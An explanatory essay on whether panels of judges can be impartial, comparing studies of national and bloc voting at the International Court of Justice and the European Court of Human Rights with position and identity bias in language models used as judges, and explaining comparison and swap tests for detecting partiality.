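# Can panels of AI judges be impartial? Evidence from international courts and from language models used as judges

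## International judges, model judges and how partiality is detected

An international court is a bench of judges from different countries who decide disputes in which at least one party is a state. Every judge is a citizen of some state, and lawyers and diplomats have argued for a century about whether nationality affects the verdict. Scholars have tried to find out since the 1950s by counting votes. Developers now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade the answers of other models, and some institutions use them to help decide real disputes. A *model judge* is a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs, or that decides a dispute or drafts the decision. A model judge also has an origin, because a company in a particular country built it, and some of the answers it grades may come from that company's models.

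Both settings often use a *panel* as a safeguard, combining the votes or scores of several judges, human or model, into one result. How well a panel protects the parties depends on what its members favour and whether they all favour the same thing. *Partiality* is a judge's tendency to favour a party because of who the party is, with the merits held equal. *Own-side partiality* is partiality towards a party the judge belongs to, such as a judge's own state or a model's own family (the models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry). *Bloc partiality* is partiality towards a party that resembles the judge's own side or is allied with it, when that side is absent from the case.

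### Two international courts

The International Court of Justice, in The Hague, is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, and only states can be parties to its cases. Under its Statute, the court has fifteen members, no two of them nationals of the same state, who serve renewable terms of nine years. Five seats fall vacant every three years. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Electing ICJ Judges* (2026), the UN General Assembly and the Security Council fill them by separate secret ballots, and a candidate needs an absolute majority in both, which means 97 votes in the Assembly and eight in the Council, where the veto does not apply.

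The Statute requires electors to bear in mind that the bench as a whole should represent the "main forms of civilization" and the principal legal systems, but regional quotas exist only by custom. *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2004) gives the customary distribution at the time: five seats for western Europe and "other" states such as the United States and Australia, three each for Africa and Asia, and two each for Latin America and eastern Europe. The court does not always match this distribution. In the election of 3 November 2026, candidates from Britain, France, Singapore and Jordan won majorities in both the General Assembly and the Security Council in the first round, so the Asia-Pacific group kept four seats (*The 2026 ICJ Election*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). That left one vacancy, although an African and a Latin American judge had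 held two of the five seats being filled. A country's regional classification can also change. Jordan counted as African until 1999, when it was reclassified as Asian and a Jordanian could succeed a Sri Lankan. Anyone who wants to measure bloc partiality must therefore first decide which states make up a bloc, because the court's own practice provides no fixed definition.

A permanent judge whose state is a party to a case, called a *national judge*, keeps the right to sit in it, though a president in that position gives up the chair for the case. A judge who earlier acted as counsel in the same case, by contrast, must stand aside. A party with no national on the bench may choose an *ad hoc judge* for that case, who votes on equal terms with the other judges, so the bench can grow to seventeen. It decides by majority, and the president has a casting vote in a tie.

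The lawyers who devised this arrangement disagreed about how nationality affects a judge. Donoghue (2022) described the disagreement in *Speech of Judge Joan E. Donoghue*, an address she gave as the court's president. The committee that designed the court's predecessor reported in 1920 that there was "no danger" of judges favoring their own states. A committee of the predecessor's judges, formed in 1927, thought no influence on men was "more powerful, more pervasive, or more subtle" than the tie to their homeland. The 1920 drafters had considered removing judges from cases involving their own states but decided to add ad hoc judges instead, chiefly so that states would trust the court enough to use it.

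Donoghue thought that nationality surely affects how a judge approaches a case. But she argued that one guaranteed vote out of sixteen or seventeen is of little use to a state, and that an ad hoc judge helps more during deliberations, by making sure that colleagues have properly weighed the state's arguments. States seem to have come to agree. In cases begun between 1946 and 1955, over 80 per cent of ad hoc judges were nationals of the state that appointed them, compared with 18 per cent in cases begun between 2012 and 2021.

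The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, mostly hears complaints by individuals against governments. It applies the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), better known as the European Convention on Human Rights, and has one judge for each of the 46 states that belong to the convention. Since 2010 its judges have served a single nine-year term. A Chamber of seven judges normally hears a contested case. A Grand Chamber of seventeen hears exceptional cases that raise a serious question of interpretation or that a party has had referred after losing in a Chamber. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judicial formations & Administrative entities* lists the Grand Chamber's members as the court's president and vice-presidents, the presidents of its five Sections, the national judge, and others drawn by lot.

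The respondent state's judge always sits in both the Chambers and the Grand Chamber. If that judge is unavailable, the president of the bench appoints an ad hoc judge, generally from a list the state submitted beforehand. At the lowest level, a single judge rejects plainly inadmissible applications, but may not handle any against the state he or she was elected for.

At the International Court of Justice in The Hague, each side can have a judge of its own, so two partial votes may offset each other. When a person sues a government at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, only the government has its own judge, so a partial vote by that judge may not be offset.

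### How a model judge works

A model judge works from a prompt, a block of text that contains instructions and the material to be judged. In grading, the material is usually a question and one or two answers; in a dispute, it is the facts, the rules and each party's arguments. The two main grading formats are *scoring*, in which the model rates a single answer on a scale, and *pairwise choice*, in which it picks the better of two answers, labelled A and B. The model replies in ordinary text, and a program called a parser extracts the verdict.

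Each of these steps can change the result while the answers stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran eight model judges on four collections of human-labelled judgments, three pairwise and one with a three-level score. On one collection they also reversed the order of the two answers. The smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, changed its verdict in 32 per cent of cases, and a much stronger judge did so in 14.7 per cent. Meaningless padding also swayed the judges, though it swayed the stronger ones less. The parser can introduce bias too. In one of the experiments, the software recorded a vote for A whenever it could not read the model's opening verdict. It kept no log of these failures, so nobody can tell how many of the votes for A were real.

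A preference for whichever answer comes first is unfair to the second answer, but it isn't partiality in the sense defined above because it doesn't depend on who wrote the answers. An experimenter who is careless about their order can easily mistake this preference for partiality.

A panel of model judges can consist of one model sampled several times, since models choose words with some randomness, or of different models that each vote once. Repeated samples helped little in experiments by Yang and colleagues, because one model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Panels usually decide pairwise choices by majority vote and combine scores by averaging, and the two rules can disagree. Suppose four of five judges give one answer 8 out of 10 and its rival 7, while the fifth gives the first answer 1 and the rival 7. The first answer wins the vote four to one but loses on average score, 6.6 to 7.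 A judge biased against one answer has only one vote under majority rule, but can shift an average further by giving a more extreme score.

### What impartiality is, and what it is not

A judge is impartial if, given the merits of a case, the identity of the parties makes no difference to the judge's vote. Formally, let *m* be the merits, meaning everything in the case that the law treats as relevant, and let *p*(*m*; *a*, *b*) be the probability that the judge votes for applicant *a* against respondent *b*. The judge is impartial if, for any given *m*, this probability is the same for every *a* and *b*. A judge who votes against compatriots to look fair is partial under this definition, as is one who votes for them out of patriotism.

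Impartiality is distinct from accuracy and consistency, although people often associate the three. A judge who decides by tossing a coin is impartial but wrong half the time. A judge who gets 95 out of 100 cases right is accurate, but still partial if all five errors benefit the judge's home state. Consistency means giving the same verdict to the same case on different days, which a judge who always sides with compatriots also does.

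Independence means freedom from outside pressure, above all from whoever appoints or reappoints the judge. Lack of independence is a plausible cause of partiality, but a patriotic judge under no such pressure may still favour their country, and a judge who needs a government's support may still rule against it. Statisticians also call judges independent when their errors are unrelated to one another, which is a different property that a panel also needs. Impartiality does not require neutrality between outcomes. An impartial judge may uphold nine claims in ten because nine were good, or because the judge reads the law equally generously for every applicant.

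A judge who favours all governments equally is a harder case for the definition. This has no effect in The Hague, where governments are on both sides, but in Strasbourg it counts against the individual in every case. Swapping France for Moldova as respondent would not change this judge's vote, so the judge has no favourite among states. The vote might well be different, though, if a private body had done what the government did. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the law gives governments a latitude that it denies to others, which is a question about *m* and not about the judge's votes. *Disposition* is a convenient term for a judge's general tendency to favour a type of claim or litigant, such as applicants, governments or companies. It deserves its own name because the remedy is different, since replacing a French judge with a Moldovan one does not help if both favour governments.

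A judge who votes for their own state when it has the better case has voted correctly and may be impartial. Whether they are depends on how they would have voted if the other state had had the better case. An impartial judge would have voted for the other state, while a partial one would still have voted for their own. Both cast the same correct vote in the actual case, so a partial judge can be right, and no single vote can show whether a judge is partial, however strong the suspicion.

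A whole bench can also be unanimous and wrong, with or without being partial. The law may have been obscure and every judge may have misread it in the same way, in which case the bench was impartial but inaccurate. Or every judge may have disliked the losing state. This is a *shared lean*, a partiality or disposition that most members of a panel have in the same direction. The votes are identical in both cases, so unanimity, which people often take as a sign of fairness, does not show whether the bench was impartial.

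### The comparison test

If partiality is different from error, it might be possible to study it without knowing which verdicts were wrong. Posner and de Figueiredo tried to do this by looking only at the pattern of votes. They wrote that the ideal method would be to compare each judge's vote with the proper outcome of the case, but that outcome is rarely obvious, and an unbiased judge can get it wrong. An unbiased judge from state X should be no more likely to vote for X than an unbiased judge from state Y. If Z is an ally of X and an enemy of Y, the judge from X should also be no more likely than the judge from Y to vote for Z. Unbiased judges may often disagree, but their disagreements should not follow political lines.

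The *comparison test* measures partiality by how one judge's votes differ from other judges' votes on the same cases. In an invented record, Judge X, from state X, sits with three colleagues whose states never appear as parties. State X is the applicant in the first four cases and is not involved in the last four.

| Case | Applicant v. respondent | Judge X votes for | Colleagues voting for the applicant |
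|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X v. K | applicant | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | X v. L | applicant | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | X v. M | applicant | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | X v. N | applicant | 0 of 3 |
| 5 | K v. L | applicant | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | L v. M | applicant | 2 of 3 |
| 7 | M v. N | applicant | 1 of 3 |
| 8 | N v. K | respondent | 0 of 3 |

Judge X voted for the home state in all four of its cases. This alone is weak evidence of partiality, since the state might have had a strong case each time. The judge's colleagues, who heard the same arguments, cast 6 of their 12 votes for the state, or 50 per cent, which leaves a gap of 50 percentage points. Patriotism doesn't explain the whole gap, because Judge X also sided with applicants more often than the colleagues did in cases that didn't involve the home state, 75 per cent of the time against 50. Judge X seems to favour applicants in general by about 25 points, and subtracting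 this leaves 25 points of partiality towards the home state.

The subtraction works because judges on one bench hear the same case. Suppose a judge's inclination to vote for the applicant is the sum of four things: the effect of the case itself, which is the same for every judge; the judge's disposition; the judge's partiality, if a favoured party is present; and chance. Comparing two judges on one case removes the effect of the case. Subtracting the same two judges' difference in neutral cases then removes disposition, leaving partiality and chance. The method does not require anyone to decide who should have won.

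Posner and de Figueiredo tested for partiality with a regression. One variable recorded whether the judge came from the applicant state, another whether the judge came from the respondent state, and others covered alliances and similarity in wealth or political system. They also used *fixed effects* for cases, which give each case its own constant to account for whatever affected all the judges in it. Finally, they controlled for characteristics of the judge and the judge's country.

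The 25-point estimate in the table could be due to chance, because it depends on one vote. If Judge X had also backed the applicant in case 8, the estimate would be zero. A real study needs many judges and many cases, and it has to decide what counts as a vote. A single judgment in The Hague may contain ten rulings. A judge who sides with the applicant on nine points of jurisdiction and with the respondent on a tenth that ends the case has, in practice, voted against the applicant. Posner and de Figueiredo ran their analysis both by ruling and by case and got similar results.

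A gap between judges can also have causes other than partiality. Judges trained in different legal traditions may honestly read a rule differently, and a state is likely to argue in the tradition of its own lawyers. Ad hoc judges are a harder case, because a state can choose one who already agrees with its argument. A state whose claim rests on a broad reading of the right of self-defence might appoint a foreign professor who has defended that reading for thirty years. If the professor voted for the state and the other judges were divided, the comparison test would show a gap, even though the professor would have accepted the same argument from the other side. The professor would be impartial by the definition above, despite the partisan appointment. This possibility cannot be rare, since most ad hoc judges are no longer nationals of the states that choose them.

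The gap can also be too small, because judges in The Hague deliberate in private before they vote. Donoghue gave the example of an ad hoc judge who, when the other judges are being persuaded by one exhibit, reminds them of another that points the opposite way. If a partial judge persuades colleagues like this, their votes move closer to that judge's and the gap shrinks, even though the judge's effect on the verdict has grown.

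Most importantly, the comparison test cannot detect partiality that all the judges share. If all four judges in the table favor X somewhat too much, and to the same degree, the subtraction that removes the merits of the case also removes their partiality, and the panel gets a perfect score.

### The swap test

The *swap test* measures partiality by exchanging or hiding the parties' identities and checking whether the verdict changes. It does not require comparing a judge with colleagues. For sitting judges the test remains a thought experiment, because no court will hear a case a second time with the names reversed, but researchers can run it on a model judge with a few lines of code.

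The four judges in case 4 from the table, X against N, could also be models. An experimenter could run each one 100 times on the original file and 100 times on a copy that swaps the parties, so that N brings the claim and X defends it, with the same facts and arguments. The results, again invented, might look like this.

| Judge | Votes for the applicant when X brings the claim | Votes for the applicant when N brings the same claim | Lean towards X (half the difference) |
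|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 80 | 10 | 35 |
| Each colleague | 30 | 10 | 10 |

An impartial judge would have the same number in both columns. The difference between the columns counts a judge's lean twice, once when it helps X as applicant and once when it helps X as respondent, so halving it puts it on the scale of the earlier table. Judge X leans towards X, the home state, by 35 points. The comparison test gave 25 because it measured Judge X against colleagues who themselves lean towards X by 10. Judge X also favours applicants more than the colleagues do. Averaged over the two versions, Judge X votes for the applicant 45 times in 100 and each colleague 20 times, the same 25-point difference as in the cases where X was absent.

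Exchanging the names cannot distinguish a preference for X from a dislike of N, so a thorough experimenter would repeat the test with other opponents, or with neutral labels in place of one or both names. The order of the answers also has to stay fixed or vary at random. The study by Yang and colleagues reversed only the position of the answers, and a judge that changes one verdict in seven when only position changes will often appear partial to a name if names and positions move together. The professor with thirty years of publications would rightly pass this test, because the vote follows the argument.

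The swap test's weak point is its assumption that the parties' identity is legally irrelevant, so that both versions of a case have the same merits. Between states, identity often matters legally. When the court in The Hague decided Nicaragua's case against Colombia in April 2022, it had to rely on customary law because Colombia, as Donoghue noted, is not a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. If another state took Colombia's place, different rules might apply, and a judge who then voted differently would be doing the job correctly. States also differ in the treaties they have signed, the reservations they attached and the conduct by which they have bound themselves. A swap can keep the merits the same only if the case file states all such facts and moves them along with the argument. With real states, that can mean giving them a false history, which a model trained on the actual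 history may detect.

Removing names does not always hide who the parties are. Judges could recognise Cambodia and Thailand from a description of a dispute over a well-known temple on their border. When a model grades other models' answers, the answers may have no names attached, and only the wording can identify the author. An experimenter can attach a false label to an answer to test how the judge responds to labels, but this does not test how it responds to a familiar style. Rewriting the answer to disguise its style risks changing its quality.

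### Which cases reach a verdict

Both tests apply only to cases brought before a judge, which are not a representative sample of all disputes. Litigation costs money, so when the law is clear and both sides can foresee the result, they settle. The hard cases go on to judgment. Posner and de Figueiredo acknowledged that judges might mostly follow the law, and that politics might affect votes only in the cases left after the easy ones disappear, where the law is unsettled. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. About half of the 103 cases filed in The Hague by 2004 had dropped out before any substantive decision, and the study uses the 56 in which the judges voted on one.

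An invented example shows how much settlement can change the measured gap between a judge and the judge's colleagues. Suppose that 80 of 100 disputes involving state X are easy, and Judge X and the colleagues vote alike in them. In the other 20, Judge X supports the home state 90 per cent of the time and the colleagues do so 50 per cent of the time, a gap of 40 points. If every dispute went to judgment, the measured gap would be 8 points, but if the easy ones settle, it is 40. Fixed effects for cases do not remove this difference, because they make the comparison fair only within the decided cases. Both figures are correct, but the 40-point gap describes only the hard disputes. It matters to a state with a hard case, but should be used cautiously as evidence of how much of international law is politics.

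The selection of cases can also hide partiality. Most cases at the International Court of Justice need consent from both states, given either for the case itself or earlier, in a treaty or a general declaration. A government that expects hostile judges can often avoid the court. By 2004, only about a third of all states had ever appeared before it. The Soviet Union never filed a case, and those filed against it ended before the judges could rule. The record may therefore lack the pairs of states for which the judges' votes would be most useful to know.

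The overall rate at which applicants win, even if it is close to half, is a poor guide to whether a court's judges share a bias. If all the judges turned against applicants, those with weak claims would notice and stop suing. The remaining claims would be stronger, and the win rate might drift back towards its earlier level.

In Strasbourg, much of the filtering happens inside the court. Single judges reject plainly inadmissible applications. After this procedure began in 2010, they cleared a backlog of more than 100,000 applications in less than five years, according to the European Court of Human Rights. Chambers vote on the remaining cases, and the Grand Chamber votes on a few of the most contested questions among them. One would therefore expect Grand Chamber votes to leave more room for partiality than Chamber votes, even if the judges behaved identically in both.

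Settlements affect which disputes reach a court, and the people who build a benchmark choose which questions it contains. Yang and colleagues used one collection of pairs that its makers had designed to mislead the judge. From another collection, they removed every pair on which the human raters' majority verdict was a tie, which left 894 pairs. Removing ties makes sense when measuring accuracy, because a tie has no right answer. It would be a mistake in a study of partiality, because a slight preference for one author can decide the verdict when a pair is evenly matched.

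## How judges at the International Court of Justice vote

The votes that judges cast in their own states' cases are the easiest to study, because nobody has to decide which states form a bloc. Il Ro Suh (1969) found that, at the court and its predecessor between 1922 and 1967, ad hoc judges backed the states that had appointed them 108 times out of 119, or 91 per cent, and permanent judges backed their home states about 70 per cent of the time. Suh did not condemn the system because of these figures. According to *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (Ma and Guo, 2017), Martin Kuijer found in 1997 that national judges had sided with their own governments in almost 94 per cent of disputes and against them only four times. Most of the early studies compared the votes of the parties' own judges with those of the other judges, issue by issue, and concluded that the parties' judges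 were only somewhat biased, but these studies did not control statistically for other influences on a vote.

### Votes for one's own state

The study by Posner and de Figueiredo, which added such controls, exists in two versions. A draft dated August 2004 contains nearly all the detailed figures below. In the revised version, published in a journal the following year as *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) rated some of the same evidence as weaker.

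The draft covers 56 cases from 1946 to 2004. Many had more than one proceeding, typically a ruling on preliminary objections and then one on the merits. The authors recorded one overall vote per judge per proceeding, 1,437 in all. Kirchmair (2022), in *Moving the International Court of Justice from Bilateralism to Serving the Community*, reports that the published article covers 76 cases. The votes of the parties' own judges are identical in both versions, so the difference probably lies in how the authors counted cases.

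Coding a vote took some judgement. The court's early reports gave only the tally, so the authors had to work out from the written opinions who had voted which way. They counted some dissents as votes for the winner. In one case that India won, for example, an Indian judge dissented because the majority had not gone far enough in India's favour. Some outcomes could not be coded clearly as a win or a loss. France formally won the cases over its nuclear tests because it had stopped testing by the time the court ruled, but the authors remarked that in practice this looked more like a defeat.

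The first three rows of the following table show how often a party's own judge voted for that party, and the last two show how often the other judges did.

| Judges | Votes for the applicant | Votes for the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent judges from that state | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
| Ad hoc judges appointed by that state | 57 of 63 (90.5%) | 37 of 41 (90.2%) |
| Both together | 72 of 81 (88.9%) | 71 of 79 (89.9%) |
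| Other judges, 2004 draft | 656 of 1,356 (48.4%) | 638 of 1,358 (47.0%) |
| Other judges, 2005 article | 648 of 1,277 (50.7%) | 629 of 1,277 (49.3%) |

The draft and the article give different figures for how often the other judges voted for the applicant, because the draft counts respondents' own judges among them. Those judges cast 79 votes, only 8 of them for the applicant. Removing those votes changes the draft's 656 of 1,356 to 648 of 1,277, the figure in the article. Measured against the article's baseline, which is the better one, an applicant's own judge is 38 percentage points more likely than the rest of the bench to support the applicant, and a respondent's own judge is 41 points more likely to support the respondent. Because the gaps favor opposite sides, a general tendency to favor applicants could not explain both.

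Three large states have each been before the court often enough to show the pattern individually. According to the draft, the American judge voted for the United States in 17 of 21 proceedings, and the United States won 9. The British judge voted for Britain in 14 of 15, and Britain won 11. The French judge voted for France in 10 of 11, and France won 7.

Another 2005 article, by Adam M. Smith, examined the court's cases up to 2000. It found that ad hoc judges voted for the states that appointed them 89 per cent of the time, and permanent judges voted for their home states 70 per cent of the time. Smith thought these percentages exaggerate national bias, because a judge may reach the same vote through impartial legal reasoning. Kirchmair replies that comparing judges' votes with their colleagues' votes rules this out. This is a good reply for permanent judges, because their colleagues supported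 the same states only about half the time. It is weaker for ad hoc judges, because a state can pick them for views they already hold.

Smith's figure of 70 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the draft, in which permanent judges voted for their home states in 49 of 56 proceedings, or 87.5 per cent. The difference may come from how votes were coded. Until somebody recodes the cases, the safest conclusion is that permanent judges support their home states about 20 to 38 percentage points more often than a neutral judge would.

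Posner and de Figueiredo also looked for signs that judges conceal their partiality. Since a respondent needs to win only one decisive issue, a respondent's judge who wants to look fair can vote against the home state on minor points without hurting its case. They report in their draft that respondents' judges supported their states in 85 per cent of cases but on only 80 per cent of issues, while applicants' judges did so in 77 per cent of cases and on 85 per cent of issues. But neutral judges also favoured applicants three percentage points more often by issue than by case. After adjusting for that, the differences are about two points for respondents' judges and five for applicants' judges, which is weak evidence of concealment.

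### Votes for similar states

A party's own judge usually faces an equally loyal judge on the other side, so the thirteen or so remaining judges often decide the case. If those judges favour states that resemble their own, that is a larger problem than the one Suh measured. Earlier scholars found little sign of such favouritism. In *Bloc Voting on the International Court of Justice*, Hensley (1978) found several groups of two or three judges who voted together, but apart from a distinctive pattern among the Soviet and Polish judges, the groups did not match the politics or culture of the judges' countries. Edith Brown Weiss (1987) reported no lasting alignment by region, politics or economics, though the Soviet and Syrian judges had always voted the same way.

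Such studies ask who votes with whom, and that question can miss bloc partiality. Two judges who each favour their own allies may still agree in most cases, because in most cases no ally of either is a party. Posner and de Figueiredo instead sorted votes by the relation between the judge's state and the parties. The draft gives the share of votes for the applicant in each situation:

| Bloc | Judge shares the bloc with the applicant only | With the respondent only | With both | With neither |
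|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 67% of 12 votes | 25% of 171 | 57% of 153 | 54% of 1,101 |
| European Union | 59% of 44 | 17% of 65 | 33% of 3 | 52% of 1,325 |
| NATO | 57% of 54 | 31% of 171 | 48% of 105 | 54% of 1,102 |
| Permanent members of the Security Council | 63% of 41 | 45% of 107 | 38% of 8 | 50% of 1,216 |
| Region | 51% of 123 | 36% of 157 | 50% of 331 | 54% of 830 |

The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Judges from its member states voted for the applicant 67 per cent of the time when only the applicant belonged to it, and 25 per cent of the time when only the respondent did. This is the most striking contrast in the table, but the 67 per cent represents just 8 of 12 votes, so it is less reliable than the 25 per cent.

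The four OECD cells add up to 1,437, which is every vote in the study, so they include votes by the parties' own judges. When the United States is the respondent, the American judge counts as an OECD judge supporting an OECD state, and partiality toward the judge's own side can be mistaken for partiality toward the bloc. This cannot explain the whole pattern. Even if all 79 votes by respondents' own judges were among the 171, which is impossible because many respondents were not OECD members, the remaining judges would have voted for the applicant only about 38 per cent of the time.

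The other problem is that the cells compare votes in different cases. Judges who share a bloc with the respondent support it far more than the baseline, but judges who share a bloc with the applicant support it at about the baseline rate (57 against 54 per cent for NATO, and 51 against 54 for region). Partial judges ought to favour a state from their own bloc whichever side it is on. One explanation that doesn't involve partiality is that western respondents had good defences, in which case judges from everywhere would have voted for them.

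### What the regressions add

To hold the case constant, the authors used a *probit regression*, a standard method for outcomes that are either yes or no. It adds up the factors that push a judge towards the applicant and converts the sum into a probability:

P(vote for applicant) = Φ(*a* + *b*·own state is applicant + *c*·own state is respondent + *d*·likeness + judge constant + case constant)

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The case constants are fixed effects that account for the merits of each case, and a second set of constants accounts for each judge's disposition. The draft reports estimates with neither set of constants, with each set alone, and with both. Once each case has its own constant, unanimous cases drop out because the constant fully explains their votes. With both sets, 1,157 of the 1,437 votes remain. These estimates therefore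 describe only cases that divided the judges, within a set of cases that settlement had already narrowed.

Judges favor their own side in every version of the analysis. With judge constants, being on the applicant's side raises the probability that a judge votes for the applicant by 0.44, and being on the respondent's side lowers that probability by 0.40. With both sets of constants, the increase is 0.52 and the decrease is 0.55.

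The wealth measure is the gap in log income per head between the judge's state and the respondent, minus the gap between the judge's state and the applicant. It is positive when the judge's state is closer in income to the applicant. In the regressions that add only wealth to the own-state variables, each unit raises the probability of a vote for the applicant by 0.11 to 0.15, and the effect is significant at the 1 per cent level in all four sets. For a judge whose state is as rich as the applicant and three times as rich as the respondent, the highest estimate implies that wealth adds about 16 percentage points to the chance of a vote for the applicant. This evidence is weakened by missing income data, which cuts the fullest version of this regression to 474 votes.

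The result for political systems is less robust. Each point by which the judge's state is closer to the applicant on a scale of democracy adds 0.02 to the probability, so a ten-point difference would change it by about 20 percentage points. But the effect falls to 0.00 in every regression that includes wealth. The draft describes the democracy effect as robust to adding other factors, but this is true only of the regressions that leave wealth out. The figures don't show whether the effect disappeared because wealth was the real influence or because votes that lack income data were dropped.

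Contrary to the prediction, judges were somewhat *less* likely to support an applicant from their own region, though neither regional effect was significant when both sets of constants were included. NATO membership seemed to help respondents, but the effect changed sign when wealth was added to the regression. The authors called the reversal probably spurious and said they did not understand why the cases with missing income data differed from the rest. Region and NATO together were significant only at the 10 per cent level, in a regression accompanied by a note advising readers to take it "with a grain of salt".

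The published article reflects these doubts. In the draft's abstract, Posner and de Figueiredo claim strong evidence that judges favor states similar to their own in both wealth and political system. In the 2005 article, they claim strong evidence only that judges favor their home states and states of similar wealth. They report weaker evidence for political system, weaker still for shared language and religion, and little or none for region and military alliance. Only the draft, therefore, supports citing the study as evidence of bloc voting in general.

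### How much the bloc results can bear

States that are similar in one way are often similar in others, which makes it hard to tell which similarities influence judges. France and Germany, for example, share a region, two alliances, an income level and a form of government, so a French judge's vote for Germany cannot show which of these mattered. Statisticians call this problem multicollinearity. It does not explain away the influence that some kind of similarity appears to have on judges.

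Kirchmair raises a different objection to the democracy result, which is that autocracies may lose more often because they break international law more often. That would distort a raw count, but not a regression with case constants, because an autocracy that deserves to lose should lose the votes of all judges equally. But if judges from democracies vote against an autocracy and judges from autocracies vote for it, the gap still does not show which group has departed from the law, and one of the groups could be perfectly impartial.

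The more than a thousand votes come from only 56 cases, and judges who have spent weeks deliberating together do not vote independently, so the votes are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The draft also includes a tentative forecast, meant to be revised, for a case then pending, Yugoslavia against France, over NATO's bombing in 1999. The model predicted an eight–eight tie, with the casting vote of the court's Chinese president deciding for France. In December 2004 the court unanimously dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. One wrong forecast does not refute the model, but a model fitted to disagreements is of little use when the law, or the judges' wish to avoid a question, leads them all to vote the same way.

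### The court after 2004

Ma and Guo repeated the analysis for 2005 to 2016, using the 18 of the court's 32 decided cases in which the judges voted on substantive issues. The applicant's own judges supported it 15 times out of 17, and the respondent's own judges supported it 16 times out of 18. The other judges split almost evenly, 119 votes to 116. These rates are nearly identical to the earlier ones. However, 33 of the parties' 35 judges were ad hoc, so the new figures add very little evidence about permanent judges.

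The four exceptions occurred in Djibouti's case against France, Romania's against Ukraine, Nicaragua's against Colombia, and the frontier dispute between Burkina Faso and Niger. In all four, the bench was unanimous on the main claim. In the other fourteen cases, all 27 of the parties' own judges voted for their own side. Over the twelve years, then, a state's own judge voted against it only when no other judge supported it. Judges who vote for their own state can also have the support of judges from other countries. When Australia won its case against Japanese whaling by twelve votes to four in 2014, the Japanese judge dissented along with judges from France, Morocco and Somalia.

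Ma and Guo found no effect of wealth or democracy among the other judges. They had only 235 such votes, compared with 1,277 in the earlier study, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Their finding fails to confirm the earlier result on wealth but does not refute it. They also reported strong evidence that judges favour states that share their own country's majority language. Such an effect is possible, but there are too few votes to establish it. Judges who shared a language with the respondent supported it in 11 of 14 votes, compared with 47 per cent for other judges. Those who shared a language with the applicant supported it in only 7 of 16 votes, a slightly lower rate than other judges. Ma and Guo point out that in six of the nine votes against the applicant, the judge's country and both parties shared a language, which explains part of the anomaly. However, in the regression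 that also takes account of the judge's own state, the effect for respondents narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, and the effect for applicants disappears. Their regression equation has no case constants either.

The restriction to substantive rulings also excluded a suggestive case. In 2016 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, lost its suits against Britain, India and Pakistan over nuclear disarmament because the court held that no legal dispute existed. Kirchmair notes that six of the eight judges who took that view came from states with nuclear weapons. Those states shared a stake in the outcome, but no variable for region, wealth or language would have grouped them together.

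Dyevre (2025) used the court's divided votes up to January 2023 to place judges on a scale, with those who often vote together close to one another. This method did not require choosing in advance which similarity, such as wealth or alliance, to test. The main division is between pro-Western and anti-Western judges, and it matches how their home states vote in the UN General Assembly. A state's voting record there also helps to predict which colleagues its judge will side with. This is stronger evidence of political alignment than either set of regressions, because it does not depend on one doubtful measure of wealth or alliance. However, the method leaves out unanimous decisions.

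Votes since 2022 only partly fit this pattern. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine by thirteen votes to two, with the Russian and Chinese judges dissenting. In January 2024 it ordered Israel to take six measures in the case South Africa had brought under the Genocide Convention. Israel's ad hoc judge, Aharon Barak, voted for two of them, and Julia Sebutinde, the judge from Uganda, voted against all six. In *Legal Realism Perspective on the International Court of Justice Judges*, Salsabila, Aswar and Munzilin (2026) looked for legal, political and personal influences on the fifteen permanent judges in that case, but one case is not enough for a comparison test.

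A judge can favor a bloc without obeying a government, as Sebutinde's votes seem to show. According to Verfassungsblog's *From One ICJ to Another* (2025), she reportedly told a church congregation in Uganda that God was counting on her to stand by Israel, and that the whole world had been against it, "including my country". If the reports are accurate, she was following a conviction against her own state's position. Posner and de Figueiredo conceded in the published article that the motives behind the votes they counted may be psychological or cultural. Ma and Guo go further and suggest that judges may properly draw on their backgrounds when unsettled law leaves them discretion. The General Assembly pattern could have a similar explanation, since a judge who grew up, studied and worked among people who distrust the West may share that outlook without considering what the foreign ministry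 wants. The effect on the verdict is the same for a losing party, but a regression that uses a judge's state as a proxy for the judge's own views will predict Sebutinde's next vote badly.

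## Where partiality comes from: appointment, career and conviction

If the reports of her speech are accurate, Julia Sebutinde favours Israel out of religious conviction. A judge who votes for the home state may have other motives, such as patriotism or the hope of a second term. The motive matters for reform because a longer term of office might free a judge from worry about keeping the job, but it would not change the judge's convictions. When a judge is partial out of conviction, about all a court can do is keep the judge out of the case. Verfassungsblog gives the example of three judges in The Hague, Fleischhauer, Higgins and Kooijmans, who withdrew from a case between Bosnia and Yugoslavia because they had already expressed views on its subject.

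Partiality can come from four sources. *Dependence* means that the judge wants something from whoever controls appointments, usually another term or another post. *Selection* means that the appointer picked someone who already shared its views. *Identification* is a judge's attachment to a country or a legal culture. *Policy preference* is a view about what the law ought to achieve, such as how far judges should second-guess governments, and it inclines the judge towards one type of claim or litigant. Each source should produce a different voting pattern.

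| Source | Whom the judge should favour | What should change the judge's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Whoever controls the next appointment | Losing all chance of reappointment, voting in secret, or a new government with different wishes |
| Selection | The appointer, or the positions it held when it made the choice | Nothing that happens after the appointment |
| Identification | The home state and states with a similar culture | Exchanging the parties' nationalities |
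| Policy preference | One type of claim or litigant, from any country | A different legal issue |

Selection explains how a judge with a certain outlook reached the bench, so it is compatible with identification and policy preference, which explain the outlook itself. A government can choose a patriot, or a lawyer who thinks courts should leave governments alone. Selection competes more directly with dependence. Both predict that judges will side with their appointers, but only dependence predicts that they will stop when the appointer can no longer reward them.

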